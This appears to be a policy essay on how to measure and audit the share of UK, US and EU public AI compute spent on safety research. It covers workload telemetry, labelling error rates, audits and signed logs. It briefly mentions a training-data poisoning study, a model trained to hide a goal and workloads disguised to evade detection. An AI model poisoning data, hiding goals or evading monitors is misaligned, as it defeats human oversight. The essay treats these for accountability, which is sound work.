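Reading a project's code reduces the team's privacy. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) discusses special processors that would collect receipts for the work done on AI chips and confirm general claims about it without revealing the details. If a machine can't turn the receipts into such claims, a person could study them in a controlled room and take away only what she remembers. University projects don't need these measures. A reviewer could judge most of them by spending an hour with the main scripts and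 a sample of the data, with a team member there to explain them.

### What telemetry can recognise

Telemetry ranks last, but it is easy to collect for every job, and researchers have become good at using it to recognise kinds of work. An early public test came from MIT. *The MIT Supercloud Dataset* (Samsi, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) released monitoring logs from the university's cluster, covering processor and GPU use, memory and file activity. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) added 3,430 jobs in which the researchers had trained well-known neural networks, and invited others to identify each network from about a minute of seven GPU readings, including load, memory, temperature and power.

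Tang and colleagues' best method chose correctly among 26 types of network 93 per cent of the time when given a minute of data from the middle of a job. With the first minute of a job, no method based on the two standard techniques they compared did better than 83 per cent, perhaps because most programs begin by loading data and look alike while they do it. The labels were names of designs, such as ResNet for images and BERT for language, so a correct label doesn't show whether a team training BERT was studying bias or building a search engine.

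A different problem is that classifiers can mislabel unfamiliar work. *CWD* (2022) describes a classifier for cloud workloads that was also about 93 per cent accurate on types it knew. But when given a statistical program of a type it hadn't seen, it matched the program to an AI benchmark every time, possibly because both used Python-based software and it was recognising the tools rather than the task. A national machine runs many new programs written with the same few tools, so mistakes like this would be common there.

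By 2026 researchers had moved from identifying the network to detecting whether a GPU was training a model at all. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses data from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, with nine ordinary readings taken once a second. The classifier separated training from all other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and misclassified 3.06 per cent of the other work as training. The runs totalled about 117 GPU hours, little more than 1 per cent of a single Gateway award, and used at most eight GPUs at a time, so performance on a job with a thousand GPUs has to be extrapolated.

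Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 GPU. Using 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, their software classified work as training, inference or non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for language models that were new to it. Training stood out mainly because of the step that updates the model, which inference lacks. They tested one GPU and models of up to 21 billion parameters.

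Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tests whether a GPU is doing the work its operator declared, which is closer to what an auditor would ask. He recorded 23.4 hours of electric current from one GPU running a small model. His software learned the patterns of declared work and flagged anything else. It wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of five-second windows while the model was generating text as declared, and 0.1 per cent while the GPU was idle. When he left the reading of prompts out of the learned patterns, the software flagged all of that work, although it was legitimate. A company that serves one model could record every pattern in advance, but Isambard-AI's operator could not, because its users write new programs all the time.

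People who disguise their work can lower these detection rates. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) also warns that today's GPUs provide little telemetry that an outsider can trust. That matters less on a national supercomputer, where a university runs the monitoring and gains nothing from faking it. In late 2024, none of the German computing centres covered in *Energy-aware operation of HPC systems in Germany* (2024) used machine learning to classify jobs in production.

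### Why a recognised training run doesn't reveal its aim

Two teams could start from the same language model and train it further on 64 GPUs for 36 hours, with datasets of the same size. One dataset teaches the model to hide a goal, so that the team can test ways of detecting deception. The other teaches it to sell insurance. The programs do the same arithmetic on different words, so their power, memory and temperature readings would be nearly identical, and both jobs would use 2,304 GPU hours. A perfect classifier would correctly label both as training.

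Rahman and Tajdari consider it an advantage that their readings don't reveal the content of the work, because this keeps customers' data and methods private. But a project's aim has to be judged from that content, so better sensors of this kind won't reveal it.

Safety research and other work both use compute for training and inference, so the split between the two doesn't show whether a project served AI safety either. Alignment researchers often train models, while people who test for dangerous capabilities mostly run finished ones. A rise in training hours could therefore mean that safety research has increased or decreased.

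Telemetry can still reveal contradictions between what a team declared and what it ran. If a team declared that it would only query finished models, but 80 per cent of its compute hours look like training, somebody should ask why, though the reason may be innocent. Kimpson stresses that an alarm from his system means only that the work differed from the declaration. The system raised alarms just as readily for a training run that discarded every update and so left the model unchanged.

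### Searching a list when safety projects are rare

A labeller facing hundreds of abstracts will probably start with a keyword search. Take an invented list of 800 projects, of which 40 concern safety. The search finds 90 per cent of the safety projects and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

- correct matches: 40 × 0.90 = 36
- false matches: 760 × 0.05 = 38
- share of matches that are correct: 36 ÷ 74 = 49 per cent

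Fewer than half of the matches are right because the other projects outnumber the safety projects by 19 to 1, so even a low error rate among them produces many false matches. Reporting 74 safety projects would overstate the true number by 85 per cent.

The share of correct matches depends on how broadly safety research is defined. If 200 of the 800 projects were safety research under the broad definition, a keyword search with the same error rates would return 180 correct matches and 30 false ones, so 86 per cent of its matches would be correct. The search therefore works worst under the narrow definition, because safety projects are rarest there.

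Testing the search on a convenient sample can hide the problem. On a sample of 40 safety projects and 40 others, the search would return 36 correct matches and two false ones, so 95 per cent of its matches would be right. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in R-Judge, where 52.7 per cent of the records are unsafe. Labelling every record unsafe scores 0.690 on R-Judge's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models they compared. Labellers should test their method on a random sample of the real list, or correct for the difference in the share of safety projects.

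If she knows the error rates, she can recover the total without knowing which matches are false. Let *x* be the true number of safety projects:

0.90*x* + 0.05(800 − *x*) = 74, so *x* = (74 − 40) ÷ 0.85 = 40

The correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false-positive rate, though. If the search actually flags 6 per cent of non-safety projects but she assumes 5 per cent, it returns about 82 matches and she estimates 49 safety projects instead of 40.

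Reading the 74 matches is safer. At ten minutes each, that takes a little over 12 hours. The four safety projects that the search missed are harder to find because they are among 726 unflagged projects. A random check of 100 of those would have about a 55 per cent chance of missing all four. Adding more words to the search would be a better use of the time, even though it would mean reading more false matches.

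A language model that read whole abstracts would probably do better than a keyword search. If it found 95 per cent of the safety projects and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the others, it would return 38 correct matches and about 15 false ones, and a person would still have to read them all.

### Counting projects and counting hours

A correct list of projects doesn't give the share of compute. Suppose that the 40 safety projects used 10,000 GPU hours each, because most came through an entry-level route, and that the other 760 averaged 50,000:

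- share of projects: 40 ÷ 800 = 5 per cent
- share of hours: 400,000 ÷ 38,400,000 = 1 per cent

If one more safety project used 1.4 million hours, the safety share of projects would barely change, to 41 out of 801, or 5.1 per cent. The safety share of hours would jump to 1.8 million out of 39.8 million, or 4.5 per cent. Mislabelling that project would change the total safety hours by more than all the other safety projects used combined.

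Hours are the right measure for asking how much compute safety research received, and projects are better for asking how many teams are doing it. Neither measures progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model, assumes that half of the normal rate of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Quadrupling the share would then make learning only 1.5 times as fast:

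0.5 + 0.5 × √4 = 1.5

These are the model's assumptions and nobody has measured them, but safety research plausibly depends on ideas and staff as well as GPUs.

### Projects with more than one purpose

Some projects will be partly about safety under any definition. A project might use 70,000 GPU hours to train a new model, 20,000 to test it for dangerous abilities and 10,000 to study how it produces its answers. The number of hours counted toward safety depends on which of these uses the rule includes.

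| Rule | Safety hours | Mixed hours | Other hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole project, if its main purpose is safety | 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole project, if its main purpose is something else | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Split by run | 30,000 | 0 | 70,000 |
| Separate category | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |

Counting the whole project under its main purpose is simple, and anyone with the abstract and the total hours can repeat it. It also counts the preparation that safety research needs, such as training a model to study. But a single judgement about a project's main purpose can decide how 100,000 hours are classified. If the rule instead counted every project that contained any safety work, a company could spend 1,000 hours on safety tests and have all 1.4 million hours of a project counted as safety research.

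Splitting a project's compute between safety and other work more accurately reflects what the project did, and it gives teams little reason to add a token safety test. It also takes more effort, because jobs must be labeled or the team must be willing to explain its log. The 70,000-hour training run is hard to classify because the tests couldn't have happened without it.

When a project's records don't show how much of its compute served safety, labellers can put it in a separate category. Readers then get a range for total safety compute instead of a falsely precise number. The range is useless if most projects end up in that category, which might happen if a funder in a hurry puts every hard case there.

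The best rule is probably to split the project by run and, for each shared run, ask whether the team would have done it without the safety study. Training a model only to test for deception counts as safety compute, but training one that a company meant to sell anyway doesn't, even if somebody tested it carefully afterwards. Hours count as mixed only when the funder can't tell from the evidence. If 800,000 of the 39.8 million hours above were mixed, on top of 1.8 million that clearly went to safety, the funder would report a safety share of between 4.5 and 6.5 per cent.

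### A labelling procedure

A funder could label a year's projects in the following order:

1. Publish the definition as a closed list, with examples of borderline decisions.
2. Search all titles and abstracts with a generous set of words, and read every match.
3. Read the largest projects whether or not they match, until the projects read cover at least half of the hours used.
4. Have two people label each of these projects separately, as narrow safety, broad safety only, not safety, or unclear.
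5. Record the best evidence behind each label, so that a label based on an abstract doesn't look as solid as one based on code.
6. Compare the declared purpose with the usage log and any telemetry, and ask the team about contradictions.
7. Inspect code and data for projects that are large and still unclear, before the host deletes the files.
8. Split mixed projects by run.
9. Label the project again when its final report arrives, and keep both labels.

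The two readers will sometimes disagree, and the usual measure, the percentage of all projects on which they agree, is misleading when safety projects are rare. If each reader labelled a random 5 per cent of projects as safety, they would still agree on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5 per cent, of them. The measure is more informative if it includes only projects that at least one reader labelled as safety. If each labelled 40 and they had 30 in common, they agreed on 30 out of 50. A third reader should decide the other 20. If most of those disagreements are about the same question, such as whether privacy counts as safety, the definition needs a sentence that answers it.

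## Testing what the records can prove

That labelling procedure depends on records that other people made for other reasons. The statement "This project spent 40,000 GPU hours on AI safety" contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Record that would establish it | Who can see it | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project was awarded 50,000 hours | The offer letter or the funder's database | The funder, host and team, plus the public if the funder publishes awards | A later cut or top-up, or confusion between node hours and GPU hours |
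| It used 40,000 hours | The scheduler's log | The host, the team and, on request, the funder | Lost records, or charges that differ from hours run |
| A named person ran the job | The job's user ID, matched to login and membership records | The host and the person's employer | A shared or stolen account, or an AI agent using it |
| The job tested a model for deception | The code, data and results | The team, and the host until it deletes the files | A team that shows an auditor different code from the code it ran |
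| The test served AI safety | The same files, read against a written definition | Anyone who has both | A disputed definition, or a run that mainly served a product |

The claims get harder to prove further down the table, but public evidence is often scarcest for those in the middle. An outsider may learn that a project was awarded compute time and later read its safety paper without seeing how many hours it used.

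Some questions can be answered without proving all five claims. Calculating a national total for safety compute doesn't require knowing who submitted each job, but investigating misuse does. Gilham's (2024) slides about Isambard-AI describe principal investigators as legally responsible for their projects' GPU hours, so a professor may be responsible for 40,000 hours without having submitted any of the jobs.

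Usage on Isambard-AI will soon be harder to attribute. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* reports that BriCS is preparing a service that will run AI models for a wide range of users. If the service occupied 64 GPUs for a 30-day month, it would use 64 × 720 = 46,080 GPU hours, which the scheduler might record under one account. BriCS would need a second log of who sent which requests. Safety researchers who test finished models would probably use the service, and without that log some of their compute would be counted only in the service's total.

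### Rebuilding AIRR's figures from outside

Capacity is the easiest figure to find. In April 2026 a minister told an MP, in an answer on Parallel Parliament, that Isambard-AI and Dawn still had as many chips as in July 2025. The most that the two machines could supply in a year is:

(5,448 + 1,024) × 8,760 = 56,694,720 GPU hours

Figures for use are much scarcer. TechFinitive's *How the Isambard-AI supercomputer is being used* reports that almost 60 projects used around 100,000 GPU hours on the 168 chips of Isambard-AI's first phase between January and early June 2025, or about 1,700 hours each. Over 156 days, those 168 chips could have supplied:

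168 × 24 × 156 = 628,992 GPU hours

The projects therefore used only about 16 per cent of the maximum, but other work may have run on the machine, and staff were still building the second phase. BriCS had also chosen to prioritise fast access over total utilisation, according to Gilham, and a machine can only start jobs quickly if some of it is free. The full machine has 32 times as many chips, so the 16 per cent is weak evidence of how busy it is now.

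Large projects can make such averages meaningless. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* describes a team that has used more than half a million GPU hours to study how far language models generalise from their training data and how far they memorise it. That is five times what all the first-phase projects used together. The project probably doesn't count as safety research under the narrow definition, but it might under the broad one, because a model that memorises its data can repeat people's private details. An outsider adding up safety compute would have to decide whether to include it from a short paragraph, and that decision could change the total more than the decisions on dozens of small projects.

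The same collection of stories includes a University of Manchester project that retrained a weather model to map air pollution. It used "a single 8-GPU node" for two days, or 8 × 48 = 384 GPU hours. But Isambard-AI's nodes have four GPUs each. The description may be imprecise, or the team may have done this part of the work on another machine, in which case the hours shouldn't count towards AIRR. The job's entry in the log would show which explanation is right.

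Parliamentary questions could get better figures, but those asked so far have been about other things. The answer to a February 2026 question about access to computing covered machines and spending (Parallel Parliament). When an MP asked when the AIRR chips had been procured, the minister replied in June that the department doesn't hold that information centrally (Parallel Parliament). An MP who wants to know about usage should therefore ask about records that the department or UKRI ought to have, such as the GPU hours awarded and used on each access route in a given year, with AISI's hours listed separately.

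A member of the public can ask the same thing under the Freedom of Information Act. Public bodies can refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. At the standard rate of £25 an hour, the limit is 24 hours of staff time for a government department and 18 for a university. Compiling annual totals by access route should fit within that limit, but listing the purpose of every job wouldn't. Officials could also withhold some of those purposes on grounds of national security or commercial harm.

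### What AISI's work reveals about its hours

The University of Bristol reports that BriCS's director and a senior official in the science department both highlighted the same two AISI projects when reviewing Isambard-AI's first year. In one, AISI worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to test how easily someone could corrupt a language model by planting documents in its training data. A few hundred documents were enough, far fewer than the researchers expected. The other project examines how descriptions of AI in the training data affect a model's later behaviour.

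Both AISI projects are clearly safety research, even under the narrow definition, but the account gives no hours for either. An ordinary award list gives outsiders the hours but little evidence of purpose.

A paper can sometimes fill part of the gap. Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and each token of training text. Take a paper that reports training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, on GPUs that each manage 400 trillion useful operations a second:

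- operations: 6 × 10 billion × 200 billion = 1.2 × 10²²
- GPU time: 1.2 × 10²² ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 30 million seconds, or about 8,300 GPU hours

If the GPUs ran at half that speed, the run would take about 16,700 hours. The estimate also leaves out failed runs, repeats and tests, which can use more compute than the run in the paper. For a joint project, an outsider also has to know whose machines did the training. Still, a rough estimate with a known weakness is more useful than a count of papers. AISI could replace it with the true figure in one line of its acknowledgements.

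### The London Economics evaluation

BIST published London Economics' baseline evaluation of AIRR in November 2026. It covers the set-up and first period of operation of Dawn and Isambard-AI, and draws partly on a user survey. AIRR's 414 projects are spread across 43 universities, an average of just under ten per university. Salmon gives no total of GPU hours and no breakdown by purpose, so the evaluation itself is the place to check for them.

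Without a record of the GPU hours used, the project count is compatible with almost any level of use. If the 414 projects averaged 10,000 GPU hours each, they would have used 4.1 million in total, or 7 per cent of what the two machines could supply in a year. If they averaged 100,000, they would have used 41.4 million, or 73 per cent.

In a London Economics survey, about two-fifths of users said AIRR had led to new innovations, products or services, and a large majority thought the benefits were worth the time spent getting access. People who receive free computing have good reason to praise it, and a survey of users can't show what they would have achieved without it. The answers are more useful as evidence about the application process, since users who found it difficult had no obvious reason to hide that.

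The evaluation found that capacity had met demand, whereas the University of Bristol says that every call for time on Isambard-AI has been oversubscribed. Both statements can be true, because if applicants ask for 4 million hours in a call that offers 2 million, the call is oversubscribed even if a third of the machine is idle that month. They may also cover different periods. Anyone asking whether safety researchers are short of compute needs figures for both the hours funders refuse and the hours machines stand idle.

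A companion report estimates a return of £6 for every pound of public spending on AI compute in general. That measure suits projects that lead to a product. A safety test that prompts a company to delay a dangerous model might reduce measured economic output in the short run, so funders shouldn't use this measure to compare safety work with other uses of public compute.

### Work that national logs never record

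Even perfect AIRR logs would cover only a small part of British AI research, if Technopolis is right that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of demand. Almost half of the users it surveyed had access through local or private clusters, and companies relied heavily on commercial clouds, according to Salmon. National facilities accounted for just under a third of academic usage. A university safety team is therefore more likely than a company to appear in a national log, but on these figures the logs would still not cover most academic compute.

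The study was fairly small, with a four-month contract worth £162,290 that began in December 2025 (Contracts Finder, 2025). The questionnaire, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, took 15 to 20 minutes and asked people about their current GPU use and expected growth. Many users don't know their yearly GPU hours without looking them up. London Economics worked on both this study and the evaluation of AIRR's supply, so the estimate of national demand isn't fully independent of that evaluation.

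Anyone could answer. techUK's *Call for input*, from the trade body for British technology companies, invited people who used or expected to use advanced compute. The bias towards users of national facilities, which Technopolis acknowledged, could be large. If 8 per cent of usage really took place on national machines, and the people responsible for it were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the survey would show:

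(0.08 × 2) ÷ (0.08 × 2 + 0.92) = 0.15, or 15 per cent

The other 85 per cent is therefore more likely to understate than overstate what the logs miss. Either way, AIRR's logs can't serve as a sample of British AI research, let alone of British safety research.

The logs' coverage may shrink even though AIRR is growing. Salmon reports that Technopolis expects demand to reach 1.1 trillion GPU hours a year by 2031, between 27 and 33 times the current estimate, while the government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. If every national programme grew as fast as AIRR, the 15 per cent would fall to between 9 and 11 per cent. Forecasts this far ahead are often badly wrong, though, and meeting this much demand would take a vast amount of new hardware and electricity.

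### NAIRR, EuroHPC and the gaps in each programme

NAIRR is the easiest of the three to study from outside because its public list gives each project's abstract and the resources it received. A reader can use the abstracts to identify safety projects, then add up their awards. Suppose 20 safety projects received a total of 600,000 GPU hours and $500,000 in cloud credits. At Lambda's reserved H100 prices of $5.54 to $6.16 an hour, the credits would buy another 81,000 to 90,000 GPU hours. If the teams used between half and all of their awards, they would have used between 341,000 and 690,000 GPU hours in total.

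That range is wide, but it is enough to tell whether safety gets closer to 1 or 10 per cent of a programme of known size. Narrowing it would require usage data from each resource provider, and NAIRR usually gives funders that data only in aggregate.

People outside EuroHPC start from policy documents, which set ceilings for science and industry but don't show how much of each share anyone used. The EU competition that awarded four start-ups 8 million GPU hours gives an exact figure for the award, but the centres that run LUMI and Leonardo hold the usage logs. The access mode is also weak evidence of purpose, since a safety company and an advertising company could both use Fast Lane.

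| Programme | Awards | Usage | Purpose | Missing from these sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR | Call budgets, size limits and project counts | About 100,000 hours on the first phase of Isambard-AI, and over 500,000 for one project | Case studies that the operator chose | Hours awarded and used by each project |
| AISI's share of AIRR | No figure in the Roadmap or the 2025 and 2026 calls | No figure in the operator's account | Two projects described by the operator | The size of the share and the hours used |
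| NAIRR | Projects, investigators and resources | Mostly aggregates for funders | Titles and abstracts | Hours used by each project, in a common unit |
| EuroHPC | Ceilings for access modes, and some competition results | Logs held by national centres | The access mode, and any project description | Hours used by each project and for each purpose |

Acknowledgements in papers don't close these gaps, because a standard sentence like Zenith's identifies the machine but not the project or its hours.

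### How an audit would work

An auditor with UKRI's backing could find out much more, because Bristol's terms already oblige users' institutions to help with information that UKRI requires. The auditor would first check that each project's charged, expired and remaining hours add up to its award plus any top-up.

A project's accounts often won't match the scheduler's log, but the difference may have a legitimate explanation. For example, a project with 150,000 GPU hours might run jobs for 110,000 and let 30,000 expire, leaving 10,000 unexplained. If 20,000 of the hours it ran were interactive sessions, which BriCS charges at one and a half times the normal rate, the project would have been charged for 120,000 hours, which explains the missing 10,000.

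Next she would choose jobs to inspect. It is better to pick GPU hours at random and inspect the jobs they belong to, which is how financial auditors often sample large accounts. A project with a tenth of the hours would then make up about a tenth of the sample. Picking projects at random would give a 500-hour project as much attention as a 500,000-hour one.

Suppose she samples 100 hours from projects labelled as safety and finds that five went on something else. Her best estimate is that 5 per cent of the labelled hours are mislabelled, with a plausible range of about 2 to 11 per cent, which is good enough for a published total.

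Finding safety work under other labels is harder. If she draws 200 hours from the 38 million in projects labelled as something else and two turn out to be safety research, the estimate is 1 per cent, or 380,000 hours, but the plausible range is about 100,000 to 1.4 million. Finding rare work by sampling alone takes a lot of effort, so she should first read the abstracts of the largest projects, as in the labelling procedure, and then use the random sample to check for work she missed.

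For each job in the sample, the interviewer would talk to the person who submitted it, who may not be the principal investigator. The interviewer would ask that person to open the script and explain what it did. This would reveal more than asking whether the project was about safety, because it is hard to invent a convincing account of somebody else's code. At two hours per job, 100 interviews would take one person five to six working weeks. They would have to happen during the project or soon after, since BriCS may delete files 30 days after a project ends.

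An audit can't simply reuse interviews from an evaluation. The *Cloud access call*, for example, promises that the information its evaluators gather will be used only for monitoring and evaluation. Using those interviews to question a company's award would arguably break that promise and make later applicants more guarded. A separate audit clause in the offer letter is safer, because teams would know about it before they accept the compute.

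Then she would compare the jobs with the outputs. If a paper describes a training run that should take about 8,300 hours and the project used 60,000, the team may have needed many attempts, or it may have used most of the award on something the paper doesn't mention. She could tell which from the log. Twenty runs with similar names and rising success look like research, but she would ask the team to explain one long run in an unrelated folder.

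Finally, UKRI would publish the totals with the auditor's error range. Without that range, a later rise in the safety share from 3 to 4 per cent could look like a policy success when only the labelling had changed.

### What to publish and what to withhold

Taxpayers fund these machines, and governments cite them as evidence that they take AI risk seriously, so the public has a good claim to know the totals. But the records behind the totals contain people's working hours and login addresses. A start-up's rivals could also learn from the records when it began training a new model, and a hostile reader could learn which dangerous abilities AISI was testing for.

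There is a similar argument about what AI companies should disclose about their own research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues generally favour publication but would share some particularly sensitive information only with the US government. They think publishing most industry-level technical measures would reveal little because competitors already understand them. They also describe the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill that would require companies to publish a safety framework and send confidential reports on catastrophic risks to the Commerce Department.

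The same division could apply to national compute. An auditor would see job records in confidence, and the public would get yearly totals of projects, hours awarded and hours used for each access route and purpose (narrow safety, broad safety only, not safety, or unclear). Publishing six months after the year ends would make the figures nearly useless to a competitor.

If an entry covers only three projects, or one project accounts for most of its hours, people in the field could identify the researchers. UKRI could merge any entry with fewer than five projects into a neighbouring one. Leaving the entry blank wouldn't hide its hours, because readers could subtract the other entries from the total. If the total is 10 million hours and the other entries add up to 9.2 million, the blank one must be 800,000.

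That rule would always hide AISI, which is a single user, so AISI needs its own rule. A monthly figure would be a bad idea because if AISI's use jumped by 180,000 hours in one fortnight, a reader could guess that a company had lent it an unreleased model. A yearly figure, rounded to the nearest 100,000 hours, would reveal almost nothing about any one test. Ministers already publish the number of chips, and the operator already talks about AISI's projects by name, so the harm from adding one rounded number seems small, though some officials may object that it would show how much testing Britain can do. Without that number, nobody outside government can check whether AISI uses the share it holds.

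Publishing the safety share could also distort the labels. Once ministers quote it, funders will be tempted to count borderline projects as safety work, and applicants will learn which words to use. Publishing the narrow and broad totals separately would make this easier to spot, because a sudden rise in the broad total alone would be a sign of generous labelling.

### Signed logs and hardware checks

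So far all of this depends on trusting the host's records. A signed log would let an auditor check that nobody had changed them afterwards:

1. At the end of each day, the host's software calculates a hash of that day's job records together with the previous day's hash. A hash is a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and changing a single digit in the records gives a completely different one.
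2. The host signs the hash with a secret key and publishes it. The hash reveals nothing useful about the jobs.
3. Years later, an auditor who gets the records recalculates the hashes. If they match the published ones, the records are the same as they were that day.

Operators would have to correct records by adding new entries instead of overwriting old ones, which would be good practice anyway. The method strengthens claims about awards and usage, but the gain on a national machine would be modest, because it can't help if a record was wrong when the host signed it, and nothing suggests that Bristol or Cambridge falsifies its logs.

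Using the same technique on the code would be more valuable. When a user submits a job, the host could store a hash of the script, program and data. The team would keep the files, and the host could delete its copy after 30 days as it does now. If an auditor asked about the job a year later, the team would have to produce files that matched the stored hash, so it couldn't substitute a harmless script for the one it ran. Hashing a 10-terabyte dataset at 2 gigabytes a second would take about 83 minutes, but the host would need to do it only once for each dataset. A program can still download other code or data while it runs, so the host would have to record those downloads or accept that its records would be incomplete.

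Users could also sign their jobs with a physical security key. This would make a stolen password less useful and strengthen the evidence that a named person ran the job. But users could still lend their key to a colleague or sign whatever their AI agent had written.

Hardware checks go further because they don't rely on the host's software. One kind uses the receipts proposed in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A cruder kind measures electric current, which Gargiulo and Kulp tested in 2026, as did Kimpson.

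| Method | Claims it would strengthen | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed daily log | Hours awarded and used | Errors made before signing |
| Hash of code and data | What the job did | Anything the program downloads later |
| Physical key for each user | Who ran the job | Lent keys and AI agents |
| Hardware receipts | Hours used, and some facts about the job | Whether the receipts cover every chip |
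| Measurements of electric current | Whether the job was training, inference or something else | The data and the aim |

Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up verification technology so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements about AI. Two rival countries that agreed to limit certain training runs, for example, would need evidence that neither could fake. UKRI and the University of Bristol aren't rivals and could settle questions by phone, without the expense of special chips.

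The case for hardware receipts is stronger for donated and commercial compute. A company that has promised NAIRR a million GPU hours both supplies and measures them, and it benefits if the count is too high. Hardware receipts would let NAIRR check the count without seeing other customers' work. Until such hardware is available and tested at scale, NAIRR could get some of the same assurance by asking research teams to report the hours they received and comparing their reports with the company's count.

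None of these methods can establish that a job served AI safety. If a team trained a model to deceive people, somebody would still have to read the results to find out whether the team was building a deception detector or making the model better at deceiving.
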